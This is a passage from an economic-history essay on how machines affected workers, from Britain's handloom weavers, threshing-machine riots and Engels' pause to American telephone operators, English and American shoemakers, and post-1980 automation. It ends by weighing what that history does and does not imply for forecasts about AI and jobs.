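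The power loom did less to create work elsewhere. Machines already did most of the spinning, so extra demand for yarn created relatively few jobs. The price of cloth also had less room to fall. In Allen's data, the weaver and the manufacturer together received only about a third of the price, so halving that amount would have made cloth 16% cheaper. Workers spent about 8% of their income on clothing, so even if all of it had become 16% cheaper, they would have saved little more than 1% of their income, and spending that could not have created many jobs.

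The first power looms also cost almost as much to use as the workers they replaced, so manufacturers were still arguing in 1819 about whether the looms were profitable. This put the looms close to the worst case in the task model, in which a machine threatens people's work but adds little to output. Tending and repairing the looms created some jobs, but there were only 11,000 factory weavers in 1820.

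Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages did better once new tasks became common. They think such tasks became important only in the 1830s, as railways spread after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830. The tasks were not widespread, in their view, until after about 1850. Railways and heavy industry needed people for work that had hardly existed before, and factories hired more designers, repairers, maintenance workers and clerks. American methods, which used standard parts and procedures, made unskilled workers more productive.

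New tasks do not easily explain the recovery, because wages began to rise before most of them arrived. On Crafts's figures, the purchasing power of average earnings rose by 30% between 1830 and 1850. Railway building must have helped, but much of it was digging, which was an old task, so it raised the demand for labour without changing the kind of work very much.

New tasks should also have raised labour's share of income. Between 1840 and 1860, the share rose by only one percentage point in Crafts's figures and fell by more than four in Allen's. Machines may have been taking over other tasks at the same time, which would hide the effect. Acemoglu and Johnson give examples of new tasks but don't count the people who did them, so we can't check this directly. Their explanation looks stronger for the decades after 1860, when labour's share recovered in Allen's figures too, than for the end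 of the pause.

### Workers without votes or legal unions

Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that better technology would not have been enough without more power for workers. Suppose a mill worker adds 30 shillings a week to the owner's income and could earn 8 shillings elsewhere. Any wage between 8 and 30 shillings leaves both of them better off than if the worker left. If they split the 22-shilling difference equally, the wage is 19 shillings. If the worker can secure only a tenth of it, the wage is about 10 shillings. If a new machine raises what the worker adds to 40 shillings, the wage rises to 24 shillings under the equal split, but only to about 11 shillings for the worker who gets a tenth.

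The law weakened workers' bargaining position. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime, until 1824, for workers to join together to demand higher pay. Acemoglu and Johnson say the government did not enforce these laws against employers, and that mill owners agreed not to hire people who had left other mills in the same area. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832.

Ricardo's own career shows how Parliament worked. His friend, the philosopher James Mill, told him that in Ricardo's position he would look for the "rottenest Borough", according to Liberty Fund's *Editor’s Intro to Ricardo’s Speeches in Parliament*. Ricardo obtained the Irish seat of Portarlington. The economist Edwin Cannan wrote in *Ricardo in Parliament* (1894) that it had about twelve electors, whom Ricardo probably never saw. Acemoglu and Johnson fairly say that Ricardo paid little attention to power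 inside factories, but he did care about political power. In 1818 he wrote one paper on parliamentary reform and another in favour of secret ballots.

Some workers who had no legal way to press their case broke machines. The best-known attacks began in 1811 among stocking knitters in the English Midlands, who called themselves Luddites after an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Many of them attacked the knitting frames of employers who had cut pay or made shoddy goods, and the frames were an old invention. In those cases machine-breaking was more a way of bargaining over wages than a protest against new technology.

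Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812. A later act, which the website Luddite Bicentenary (2013) reproduces, set the punishment at transportation, or forced removal to a penal colony, for seven years to life. McCulloch wrote in 1821 that if Ricardo's reasoning was sound, the laws against the Luddites were "a disgrace to the Statute book".

More bargaining power would probably not have saved the handloom weavers, though. The example of the mill worker assumes an employer with profits to share. In handloom weaving, competition between merchants passed much of the gain on to cloth buyers, and a union could hardly have limited numbers in a trade so easy to enter. The strikes of 1808 and 1818 did not stop the fall in pay. Bargaining power could have helped factory workers more, because successful mill owners earned large profits, but Harley estimates ordinary returns in cotton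 at 9–13%, which leaves only a modest surplus for a union to claim.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830–32

The best evidence that labour-saving machines led to unrest comes from farming. Labourers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating harvested grain with a hand tool called a flail to loosen it from the husks. They earned up to half of their winter income this way. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it faster after 1810. A horse-powered machine raised each worker's output about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. Farmers could run the machine with horses, women and boys, so it created almost no new skilled work for the men it replaced.

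Riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents over two years. Threatening letters carried the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) asked whether the machines had caused the riots or were just more common in places that were already restless. They located machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and official farming surveys, then compared those locations with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

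That comparison could mislead, because some farmers avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and English farmers grew wheat mostly on lighter soils. Parishes with light soil had more machines and, after 1830, more riots, but they had not had more unrest earlier. This method gave an estimate of more than six extra riots for each additional recorded machine, while the simple comparison gave fewer than 0.4.

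Six riots per machine is too many to take literally, since the average parish had 0.3. Most of the gap probably comes from machines missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of these, or 11%. If the records picked up roughly one machine in nine, six riots per recorded machine would mean about 0.7 per actual machine. The method also assumes that wheat-growing parishes differed from others only in their machines. Caprettini and Voth found that the two kinds of parish had similar shares of farm workers and, where records survive, similar spending on poor relief, which makes the assumption reasonable but does not prove it.

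Having other jobs nearby made a large difference. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, but the results fit the evidence on spinners, where machines did the most damage in places with the fewest other ways to make a living.

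The authorities sentenced 252 people to death but commuted most of the sentences. The riots may still have slowed the spread of machines. Caprettini and Voth reported in the abstract of their 2017 working paper that new technology and patenting spread more slowly for decades in the areas that had rioted. They did not repeat this claim in their 2020 article, which is a reason for caution. They also say that the riots ushered in a period of institutional reform.

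### Whether reform came before higher wages

Reform came in stages over sixty years, and not every change helped workers.

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1824–25 | Repealed the Combination Acts, then let unions bargain over pay and hours while restricting picketing |
| 1832 | Gave the vote to more men with property, and gave seats to industrial towns such as Manchester |
| 1833 | Barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited older children's hours |
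| 1834 | Tried to restrict poor relief for able-bodied people to the workhouse |
| 1847 | Limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day |
| 1867 | Gave the vote to most male householders in towns |
| 1871–75 | Protected unions in law, allowed peaceful picketing and ended prison for workers who broke their contracts |
| 1884 | Extended the householder vote to the countryside |

Average wages turned upward before most of these changes. The main wage series all show steady growth from the middle or late 1830s, and in Crafts's figures the purchasing power of earnings was 35% higher in 1860 than in 1830. The 1832 act left more than four men in five without a vote, and most working men in towns could not vote until 1867. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves say that the rise of manufacturing at first gave a political voice to factory owners, whose interests clashed with workers' more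 directly than the landowners' had.

Only the repeal of the Combination Acts came early enough to have started the recovery. But purchasing power rose by just 2% in the 1820s, so any effect was slow to appear. The 1834 Poor Law should have reduced workers' bargaining power, because it made life without a job harsher. If the mill worker could get only 6 shillings elsewhere instead of 8, an equal split would give a wage of 18 shillings instead of 19. Yet wages began their long rise within a few years of that law, so workers' power seems unlikely to be the main reason the pause in wage growth ended when it did.

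The argument fits the later nineteenth century better. In Allen's figures, real wages grew faster than output per worker between 1860 and 1900, when unions gained legal protection and most men gained the vote. Unions could well have helped workers win this larger share of output. But cheap imported grain, emigration and a growing stock of capital also raised real wages, and nobody can cleanly separate these effects using national averages.

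Crafts found that the labour share hardly moved. This is a serious objection to the claim that, across the whole economy, machines were replacing workers and employers were keeping the gains, because labour's share of national income should then have fallen. It is a much weaker objection to the same claim about cotton, which was too small to show up in the national figures. All the handloom weavers in cotton together earned about £9.6 million in 1806, if they worked every week of the year, and a larger number of them earned about £5.1 million in 1820. The loss ruined a whole trade, but it was close to 2% of Deane and Cole's estimate of national income in 1801, small enough to be hidden by the errors in the labour-share figures.

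Power probably mattered more for parts of working life that wages leave out. The Factory Acts, rather than a change in the price of yarn, stopped mill owners from hiring seven-year-olds, and individual workers could not have negotiated such limits. Campaigners won some of these limits before working men could vote, with help from landowners who disliked the mill owners and from some manufacturers. The protections that depended on workers' votes came too late for the workers the first machines had replaced. In 1862, five years before working men in the towns got the vote, Britain had about 3,000 cotton handloom weavers left.

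## Do other waves of mechanisation show the same pattern?

British censuses did not record everyone's name until 1841, after hand spinning had disappeared, so historians cannot trace individual spinners. For some later machines, researchers can follow named people from one census to the next. The best evidence concerns American telephone operators and two groups of shoemakers, one English and one American. In most of these cases, people already doing the work lost more than people who started their careers later. The English shoemakers may be an exception, and the sons of American shoemakers also did badly.

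### Telephone operators

Before dial telephones, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. An exchange typically served up to 10,000 subscribers, or about 50 million possible pairs of callers, so the work grew faster than the network. By the early 1920s AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Feigenbaum and Gross calculate in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) that operators were about 2% of all working women in 1920 and 4% of young, white, American-born working women. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so far more women did the job at some point, including by their estimate nearly 14% of white American-born women born around 1900.

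Automatic switching let callers connect their own calls by turning a dial. AT&T experimented with it from 1902 and began recommending it for large cities in 1917. By 1930, 32% of its telephones had dials, and by 1940, 60% did, but the last ones did not change over until 1978. In separate work, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that the change was slow because nearly every other activity in the business depended on the operators, so AT&T first had to adapt the company and the machines to each other. Automatic switching was also profitable only in larger markets.

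In any one city, though, the change was sudden. After two or three years of preparation, engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected them to the new equipment within a few minutes.

Because the rollout was slow nationally but abrupt in each city, Feigenbaum and Gross could measure its effects. They dated each city's first changeover from AT&T's records and local newspapers, then focused on 2,845 cities of at most 100,000 people, of which 261 had changed over by 1940. Similar towns often changed at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, did not get them until 1939. City size explained the timing much better than any other factor. This matters because if AT&T had automated mainly where workers were scarce, displaced operators would have found new jobs easily for reasons unrelated to the machines.

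Following individual operators was harder, because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that people had posted on the genealogy website FamilySearch to link 16,253 operators from the 1920 census to the 1930 one, and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They could link only about one operator in six, and gave more weight to the kinds of women who were hardest to link, which should correct for some of the bias. They then compared most of the linked operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood.

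Many of the women would have stopped working anyway. Ten years later, only 41% of the whole sample, including the comparison group, had a job. Operators in cities that changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than they would otherwise have been, a fall of about a third. They were also 4 points less likely to be working at all, and those over 25 were about 7 points less likely. Those still working were 11 points less likely to be in the same occupation and industry, and were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had.

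These figures probably understate the harm. The pay measure uses each occupation's median earnings in 1940, so it misses a woman who took a pay cut without changing occupation. The census, taken every ten years, also misses unemployment between counts. A 1933 US Women's Bureau report, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after the change, 51 had jobs, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

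Young women who started work after the changeover did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%, but the share of young women with jobs did not measurably change. Of every 100 young women at work, about 1.5 fewer were telephone operators, 0.8 more worked in restaurants, and 0.5 more were typists or secretaries. Women in their early twenties often took secretarial jobs that paid about the same as operating a switchboard. Teenagers more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of the occupations open to them fell by about 2%.

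The estimated change in employment is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, and the lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66% of all young women. On the employment figures alone, it is just possible that nothing replaced those jobs, though the growth in restaurant and office work makes that unlikely. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no fall in wages, but they could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

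It is not obvious why the new jobs appeared. Dial telephones did little for productivity elsewhere, since telephone companies usually raised their rates after the change and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence for Acemoglu and Restrepo's view that firms invent new uses for workers whom machines have made available. But office work was growing across the country anyway, so these women were lucky in their timing. In the cities hit hardest early in the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after the changeover. The new jobs were also slower to appear in manufacturing cities, where employers mostly hired men.

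### Shoemakers in England and the United States

In 1851 England had about 220,000 bootmakers, roughly one worker in thirty. They worked in every part of the country, most of them by hand. In the late 1850s manufacturers began stitching the leather uppers with sewing machines, which let each worker produce more than four times as much. In one district, thousands of bootmakers went on strike for over a year to keep the machines out. The newsletter Platypus Economics, which describes a 2026 conference talk by Hillary Vipond, reports that England still had about 213,000 people in the industry in 1911.

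The total changed little, but the work changed a great deal. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces the abstract of Vipond's study, which uses more than 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911. Vipond sorted bootmakers by the task they did and found that 152,000 hand jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. Existing bootmakers rarely lost their work, and the hand trade shrank because young men stopped joining it.

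Retirement alone could explain the fall in the number of bootmakers. If 220,000 bootmakers had been spread evenly over 40-year careers, about 5,500 would have retired each year, and the trade could have lost 152,000 people in 28 years without anyone leaving early. The change in England took longer than that. Cotton handloom weaving, by contrast, shrank too fast after 1831 for retirement alone to explain it.

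Staying in a trade did not guarantee a living, however. Handloom weavers also stayed at their looms for decades while their pay collapsed, and job counts don't measure what the remaining hand bootmakers earned. Vipond thinks slow adoption and persistent demand protected the bootmakers. If customers still paid for hand-made boots, the bootmakers' earnings probably held up better than the weavers'.

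The women in the trade seem to have done worse than the men. *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2020), an early report on the project, estimated that about 30,000 women suffered technological unemployment. Many of them must have been binders, who sewed the uppers by hand. Nearly every county lost 90% of its binders. The sewing machinists who replaced them were also mostly women, but they worked mainly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire, the two counties that gained nearly half of all the new jobs. A binder in Cornwall would have had to move across the country to become a machinist. Young men choosing not to enter the trade cannot explain the binders' job losses.

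*The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) describes an intermediate version of the study, which concluded that existing workers did not move from the old jobs into the new ones. That agrees with the latest results if the older men kept making boots by hand while younger people took the factory jobs.

American shoemakers had a much harder time. Cockriel (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, studied the McKay stitcher, which factories began using in 1861. With it, a worker with little training could sew soles 60 times faster than a skilled shoemaker could by hand. In 1860 the United States had more than 130,000 shoemakers, about 2% of its workers, and they lived in most counties. Gordon McKay, who owned the patent, licensed the machine in only a few places, so the roughly 700 machines in use in 1870 were in just 15 counties. But railways carried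 the shoes everywhere, so a shoemaker's exposure to the machine depended on how cheaply factory shoes could reach his county. Cockriel compared shoemakers with men in other occupations, in counties with more and less exposure.

By Cockriel's figures, about 67% of shoemakers in the most exposed tenth of counties left the trade within ten years, compared with about 44% in the least exposed tenth. Few moved away. Some found jobs in shoe factories, but these paid less and seldom lasted. Among those who owned at least $100 of property, shoemakers in highly exposed counties owned 16% less in 1870, a loss worth about 1.3 years of a shoemaker's wages.

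Their children lost too. Before the machine, 29% of shoemakers' children were shoemakers ten years later, but in the 1860s that fell to 15%. In the exposed counties, the children moved into worse-paid work and were less likely to stay in school, and many were still in lower-wage occupations in 1900. Cockriel puts the loss at $39 million for the shoemakers and $27 million for their children. By a rough calculation, the machine saved about as much in production costs. The loss estimates depend on a model that infers what shoemaking was worth to people from how many gave it up, so they are less certain than the evidence on jobs and property.

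The people who gained came from outside the old trade. Before the McKay stitcher, new workers in the shoe industry had fathers who were richer and more literate than average, and afterwards their fathers were poorer and less literate than average. The machine therefore opened the industry to people the old trade had largely kept out, but it destroyed much of what shoemakers had to pass on to their sons.

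One likely reason for the difference between the countries is speed. American shoemakers faced competition from factory shoes almost as soon as the machine was in use, and the industry lost more than 35,000 jobs by 1870, while the English industry changed over half a century. But Vipond counted jobs across the country, while Cockriel looked at what individual men owned and what became of their children, so a study of English bootmakers' pay and property might find losses that don't show up in the job totals.

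Evidence from Sweden is closer to Cockriel's. *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution* (Bengtsson and Poignant, 2023) follows ironworkers who lost their jobs as the industry changed in the late nineteenth century. They ended up in occupations that paid around 10% less than those of ironworkers who kept their jobs. Many moved to other regions, which seems to have limited the damage.

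### The American economy after 1945 and since 1980

Studies of a single trade cannot show whether an economy as a whole is creating enough work. John Maynard Keynes addressed that larger question in 1930, when he warned of technological unemployment. He defined it, in a passage quoted in *More than programming?* (2023), as unemployment that arises when ways of saving labour outrun "the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". By that definition, the telephone operators are barely a case of technological unemployment, because young women as a group stayed in work. But an operator of 35 who never found another job was a displaced worker, even though her job loss hardly affects the national unemployment rate.

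The mid-twentieth-century United States is the most encouraging example. In March 1964 a committee of academics and activists warned President Lyndon Johnson that machines would soon cause mass unemployment. Unemployment instead fell from about 5% that year to 3.5% in 1969, even though work was changing quickly. Farming employed about 16% of American workers in 1945 and 4% in 1970. Median family income, adjusted for prices, roughly doubled between the late 1940s and the early 1970s. Sceptics about technological unemployment often cite this false alarm, as Schneider notes.

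Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to explain those decades in their 2019 article on automation and new tasks. They estimate that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year, and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017 automation reduced it by 0.70% a year, and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Over those thirty years the shortfall adds up to about a tenth.

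They inferred these effects from changes in labour's share of income in each industry, after allowing for changes in wages and the cost of capital, rather than observing tasks directly. Anything else that lowered an industry's labour share, such as weaker unions or higher profit margins, could therefore be mistaken for automation. The figures are good evidence that something changed in the 1980s, but weaker evidence that automation was the whole cause.

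Their 2022 article, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, examines who lost. It groups Americans by education, age, sex and other characteristics, and measures how much of each group's work in 1980 consisted of routine tasks in industries that later automated. According to Schneider and Vipond's summary, technology accounts for 50–70% of the rise in wage inequality between 1980 and 2016. Pay fell for some groups, including men who had not finished high school, who earned about 15% less than in 1980 after adjusting for prices. Schneider and Vipond also cite the economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that many of the new jobs of recent decades pay badly and offer little security.

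Acemoglu and Restrepo compared groups rather than following individuals, so their results cannot separate people who lost a job to a machine from younger people who never got one. If demand for a group's labour stays low for decades, newcomers with the same education suffer too. The American experience since 1980 therefore does not fit a pattern in which only existing workers lose out.

### Existing workers and newcomers

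The table sets these cases beside the two British textile trades. Shares use different bases because the studies do.

| Case | Share affected | Speed | Existing workers | Newcomers | Average wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinners, Britain | About 8% of the population | About 50 years | Lost work, often without a replacement | Few factory jobs, mostly for men and boys | Little growth until the 1830s |
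| Cotton handloom weavers, Britain | 240,000 people | Most of the fall in pay came within 15 years | Stayed, with pay down by two thirds | Some of their children found mill work | Little growth until the 1830s |
| Bootmakers, England | 1 worker in 30 | About 50 years | Men mostly stayed, many women lost work | Took factory jobs, nearly half in two counties | Rose strongly |
| Shoemakers, United States | About 2% of workers | About 10 years | Left the trade and owned less | Shoemakers' children lost, poorer families gained | Factory work paid less than the hand trade |
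| Telephone operators, United States | About 2% of working women | Minutes in each city, 60 years nationally | Less work and worse-paid occupations | As many jobs, some paying slightly less | No measurable local change |
| United States, 1947–1987 | Most industries | Four decades | Losses in some trades | New tasks made up for automation | Rose quickly |
| United States since 1980 | Routine work in many industries | Four decades | Lower relative pay, some real losses | Less-educated newcomers also lost | Rose slowly and unequally |

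Existing workers and newcomers fared differently partly because of age. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that an older operator had spent years learning skills that employers suddenly no longer wanted, while a girl of 14 could train as a typist. Newcomers still needed other jobs to go to, and the availability of those jobs varied much more than newcomers' ability to adapt. Young American women in the 1920s could find work in offices and restaurants in the same city. The daughters of hand spinners in rural Suffolk had no such alternatives, and neither did young women who left school in the cities where the Depression was worst.

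The size of the shock also matters. Dial telephones removed 2% or less of young women's jobs in one city at a time, a loss that a growing local economy could absorb. Hand spinning had occupied perhaps four times that share of the whole population.

The Economist is reassured that technology has always spread slowly. It cites the economist Robert Gordon's finding that income per person in the leading economy of the day has never grown faster than about 2.5% a year since 1300, and infers that machines destroyed jobs slowly too. The national figures support this, but they don't show what happened to particular groups of workers. Although AT&T took sixty years to replace its operators, each city lost most of its jobs for young operators overnight. American shoemakers lost customers to machines that were located in only 15 counties.

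### What historians have measured

Most of this evidence is very recent. Schneider and Vipond show that historians have argued for over a century about whether machines put people out of work in the Industrial Revolution, mostly without being able to count the people who lost work. Occupational records were patchy before the mid-nineteenth century. Late twentieth-century writers on living standards usually looked only at men's unemployment. Even recent indexes that combine several measures of wellbeing leave unemployment out, because nobody has a national series for it.

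Digitised censuses have started to change this, but Schneider and Vipond could list only a handful of studies that measure job losses directly. Besides the studies of operators, bootmakers and spinners, they cite one that compared hand and machine work across American industries in the 1890s and found that mechanisation both destroyed and created jobs. Another matched American patents with employment records and found that wages and employment fell in industries exposed to new technology. Where new jobs replaced old ones, who could take them depended largely on sex, age, education and place.

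The cases in these few studies may not be typical of mechanisation. A researcher can measure the effect of dial telephones because one machine replaced one clearly named occupation on a known date. Most machines take over only part of a job, and people may lose hours or pay without changing the occupation they report to a census. Research therefore probably undercounts these losses and overrepresents sudden, complete replacement, which is rare.

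Schneider and Vipond complain that popular books and official reports on the future of work usually skip this detail. The OECD, the research organisation of mostly rich countries, judged in 2019 that a large fall in employment was unlikely, partly because earlier technological revolutions had created more jobs than they destroyed. Even an accurate net total gives little information about displaced workers. English bootmaking lost only 8,000 jobs on net in sixty years, but nearly every county lost nine tenths of its binders.

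## What do people forecast about AI from this history?

People who write about AI use the British Industrial Revolution to support conflicting forecasts. Some expect workers to wait decades for a share of the gains, some expect mass unemployment, and others find the history mostly reassuring. Casselman (2026), in *Para entender como a IA vai transformar o trabalho*, a New York Times article republished in Portuguese by a Brazilian news site, reports that economists hope past disruptions, from the Industrial Revolution to the Great Depression, will help society prepare for AI. Krugman (2026), in *The Economics of Technological Change*, thinks we cannot use the history to predict what will happen next, but that it gives context for any scenario.

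### Warnings of a second Engels' pause

In August 2025 James Pethokoukis, a commentator who is usually optimistic about technology, warned in the Washington Post that AI could repeat Engels' pause. He wrote that Britain's leaders pressed ahead despite years of unrest and that later generations prospered. He worried that today's governments would slow AI down rather than wait. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, replied in December 2025 with *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*.

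Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) go further in *Position*, a conference paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models. They warn that living standards could "plummet for the average worker for 40 years" even if AI eventually creates new jobs. Allen's figures don't support this. He found that the average real wage stood still for about thirty years but did not fall.

Irwin and colleagues also cite Allen for the claim that hand weavers' wages stagnated because the weavers lacked bargaining power. This conflates two findings. Allen used national data on wages, output and profits, which cannot show what happened to any one trade, and he attributed the lag in wages to scarce capital. The weavers' pay fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820 rather than stagnating.

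Their comparison with railways has a similar problem, because Britain's railway boom came in the 1830s and 1840s, when wages were recovering. They cite a White House report that AI investment added 1.3% to US GDP in the first half of 2025, and they compare that rate with railway investment in Britain. They also take the report's comparison with the Industrial Revolution as a sign that the pause could recur.

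The evidence supports a more careful warning, that average wages can lag behind output for a generation, though the size of the lag depends on whose figures are right. Between 1800 and 1830, British wages fell behind output by 0.63 percentage points a year on Allen's figures and 0.16 on Crafts's. A similar lag with AI would not necessarily stop wages from rising. In Britain, a small gap was enough to hold wages almost still because output per worker grew by well under 1% a year.

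If AI raised output per worker by 2% a year for thirty years, the total rise would be 81%. With a gap between output and wage growth the size of Allen's, the average wage would still rise by 50%, and with Crafts's gap it would rise by 73%. For the average wage to stay flat, labour's share of income would have to fall from 60% to 33%, if wages and output are adjusted for inflation with the same prices. Allen estimated that the British share fell from about 60% to about half. A long wage freeze during an AI boom would therefore be much more extreme than Engels' pause.

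The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks it is much too early to say that a new Engels' pause has begun. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), he argues that so far AI has only increased the number of jobs. That is some evidence against mass unemployment but little evidence about a pause in wages, because the number of Britons in work also grew quickly during the original Engels' pause.

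The Economist suggests more useful signs to watch for in the United States: productivity rising sharply while real wages grow weakly, a jump in corporate profits, and GDP per person growing faster than 2.5% a year. Britain would not have met the growth threshold during the Industrial Revolution, when its output per worker grew at less than a third of that rate.

### Gains that depend on new tasks and on power

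Acemoglu and Johnson conclude from the weavers' history that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks or enough extra hiring in related work. They add that wages are unlikely to rise if workers cannot push for their share. They fear AI could raise average productivity while replacing many workers and making the remaining jobs worse. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative brief of May 2026 makes the same argument for a wider audience and gives closer surveillance as one way jobs could get worse. Krugman (2025), in *Technology and Jobs*, also opens a discussion of AI with Ricardo's change of mind in 1821.

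The weavers' boom after yarn became cheap supports the claim about related work fairly well. The British evidence for the claim about new tasks is weaker, and the best evidence comes from the United States in the decades after 1947.

The claim about power seems too strong, at least in the brief, which makes sufficient power for workers a condition for higher wages. In the 1790s almost no handloom weavers could vote, and from 1799 they could not legally band together to ask for higher pay. Yet as late as 1806 they earned about twice as much as factory workers, because merchants needed more weavers than they could find. Acemoglu and Johnson could answer that being scarce is itself a kind of power. If so, a policy that keeps demand for workers high might raise wages as much as one that strengthens their legal rights.

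Acemoglu and Johnson have worked with the economist David Autor on what they call pro-worker AI. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) summarises their February 2026 proposal, which favours technologies that make human skill and expertise more valuable. In Knowable Magazine, Autor describes health workers with no experience of lung ultrasound who obtained high-quality images with an AI tool. He also mentions heating and air-conditioning technicians who use AI for guidance on problems that once required a call to an expert. Johnson compares this with the rise of nurse practitioners, who do some of doctors' work without a medical degree.

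The history of mechanisation is less comforting about this plan, because the McKay stitcher also let less-trained people do skilled work, and it left existing shoemakers and their children worse off. Giving less-trained workers better tools may well be good for them and for patients, but it could hurt the people who now earn a living because the skill is scarce. Johnson says the aim is not to replace doctors, but whether they are replaced depends on how much more health care people want once it gets cheaper.

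### Errors about the weavers

In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Tawil (2026) sorts forecasters into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about ten years, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it eliminates. Tawil uses the weavers to show that the alarmed group's fears have a precedent.

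The paper illustrates the mechanism with a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout machines and one attendant. If the shop serves the same number of customers, output per worker rises fourfold and three people lose their jobs. Tawil says this is likely where demand for a product is more or less fixed, and gives hand weaving as an example. But demand for cotton cloth was far from fixed. British imports of raw cotton grew more than tenfold between the early 1790s and the early 1830s. Rising demand did not protect the weavers, who lost their living in one of the fastest-growing industries in the world, so the precedent is more worrying than Tawil's account of it.

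Several writers on AI get other facts about the weavers wrong.

| Source | Claim | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| MIT brief | The power loom spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820, and weavers' wages collapsed as a result | In 1820 the looms could make perhaps a fifth as much cloth as the hand weavers, and most of the fall in pay had already happened |
| MIT brief | By 1820 weavers earned 25% less than factory workers | They earned 99 pence against 124, which is 20% less |
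| Tawil | Employment in weaving fell sharply after the power loom spread | Wood counts 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820 and still 240,000 in 1831, and factory weaving was growing |
| Knowable Magazine | One power loom made more than 10 to 20 hand weavers | Around 1820 it matched about 1.6 good hand weavers |
| Knowable Magazine | England learned from the weavers' collapse, and reformed Parliament, factories and the Corn Laws | Parliament refused the weavers' own requests in 1808, 1811 and 1835 |

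The mistakes matter for forecasting because most of them make the machine look like the only cause. The brief's own chart shows that handloom weavers' pay fell long before their number began to fall in the 1830s. A forecaster who took the weavers as a guide to AI would therefore watch pay and the number of people entering a trade rather than wait for job losses.

### The case that the pause is no reason to slow AI

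ITIF thinks the story that workers waited fifty years for higher wages is contested at best and possibly wrong, and that activists use it to argue for slowing AI. ITIF relies on two academic articles. One, which it does not name, found that gains after 1820 were larger than even optimists had claimed. This appears to be Lindert and Williamson's 1983 article, whose estimates Feinstein overturned in 1998. The other, by Crafts, found that labour's share of national income changed little.

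ITIF leaves out that Crafts also found output per worker growing faster than workers' purchasing power, although ITIF's own *Fact of the Week* (2020) had reported it, giving a 12% rise in wages and a 16% rise in output per worker from 1770 to 1820. A 12% rise over fifty years is 0.23% a year, which a worker would hardly have noticed, so on ITIF's own figures the average British worker did wait about fifty years for a substantial raise. The disagreement is over whether anyone else got the money in the meantime.

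ITIF's explanations for the slow growth are stronger. It mentions bad harvests and debt from the Napoleonic Wars, and argues that productivity grew so slowly that there was little for either workers or owners to capture. Crafts's figures support the argument about productivity. But slow productivity growth also makes this history less reassuring about AI. If British machines did not raise national output much before 1830, the period cannot show how workers fare when a technology raises output quickly. Crafts limited his own claim to how national income was divided.

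ITIF also argues that competition forced firms with new machines to cut their prices, so owners could not keep the gains for long. That fits cotton fairly well, since ordinary profits were modest and cloth became very cheap. But the argument does not show that displaced workers were all right, because the same price cuts reduced what merchants could pay hand weavers, and foreign buyers got much of the benefit.

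The Economist's May 2026 essay makes a better case because it focuses on how fast jobs changed. It reports that few British workers moved between industries or occupations before the 1850s, and that the rate was no higher than today's. In the mid-twentieth century, the rate in the United States was at times more than twice today's, while wages rose quickly. So changes in the mix of jobs need not hurt workers on average.

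Low movement between jobs is poor evidence that workers were safe, though. The number of cotton handloom weavers was the same in 1820 and 1831, but their weekly pay fell by about a quarter. A count of occupations would also miss much of the hand spinners' loss. The essay also wrongly credits the Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, with securing suffrage for working men. Parliament rejected their petitions, and most working men in towns did not get the vote until 1867.

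The Economist's *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), an editorial in the same issue, says that the apocalypse has not arrived but that governments should put a safety net in place.

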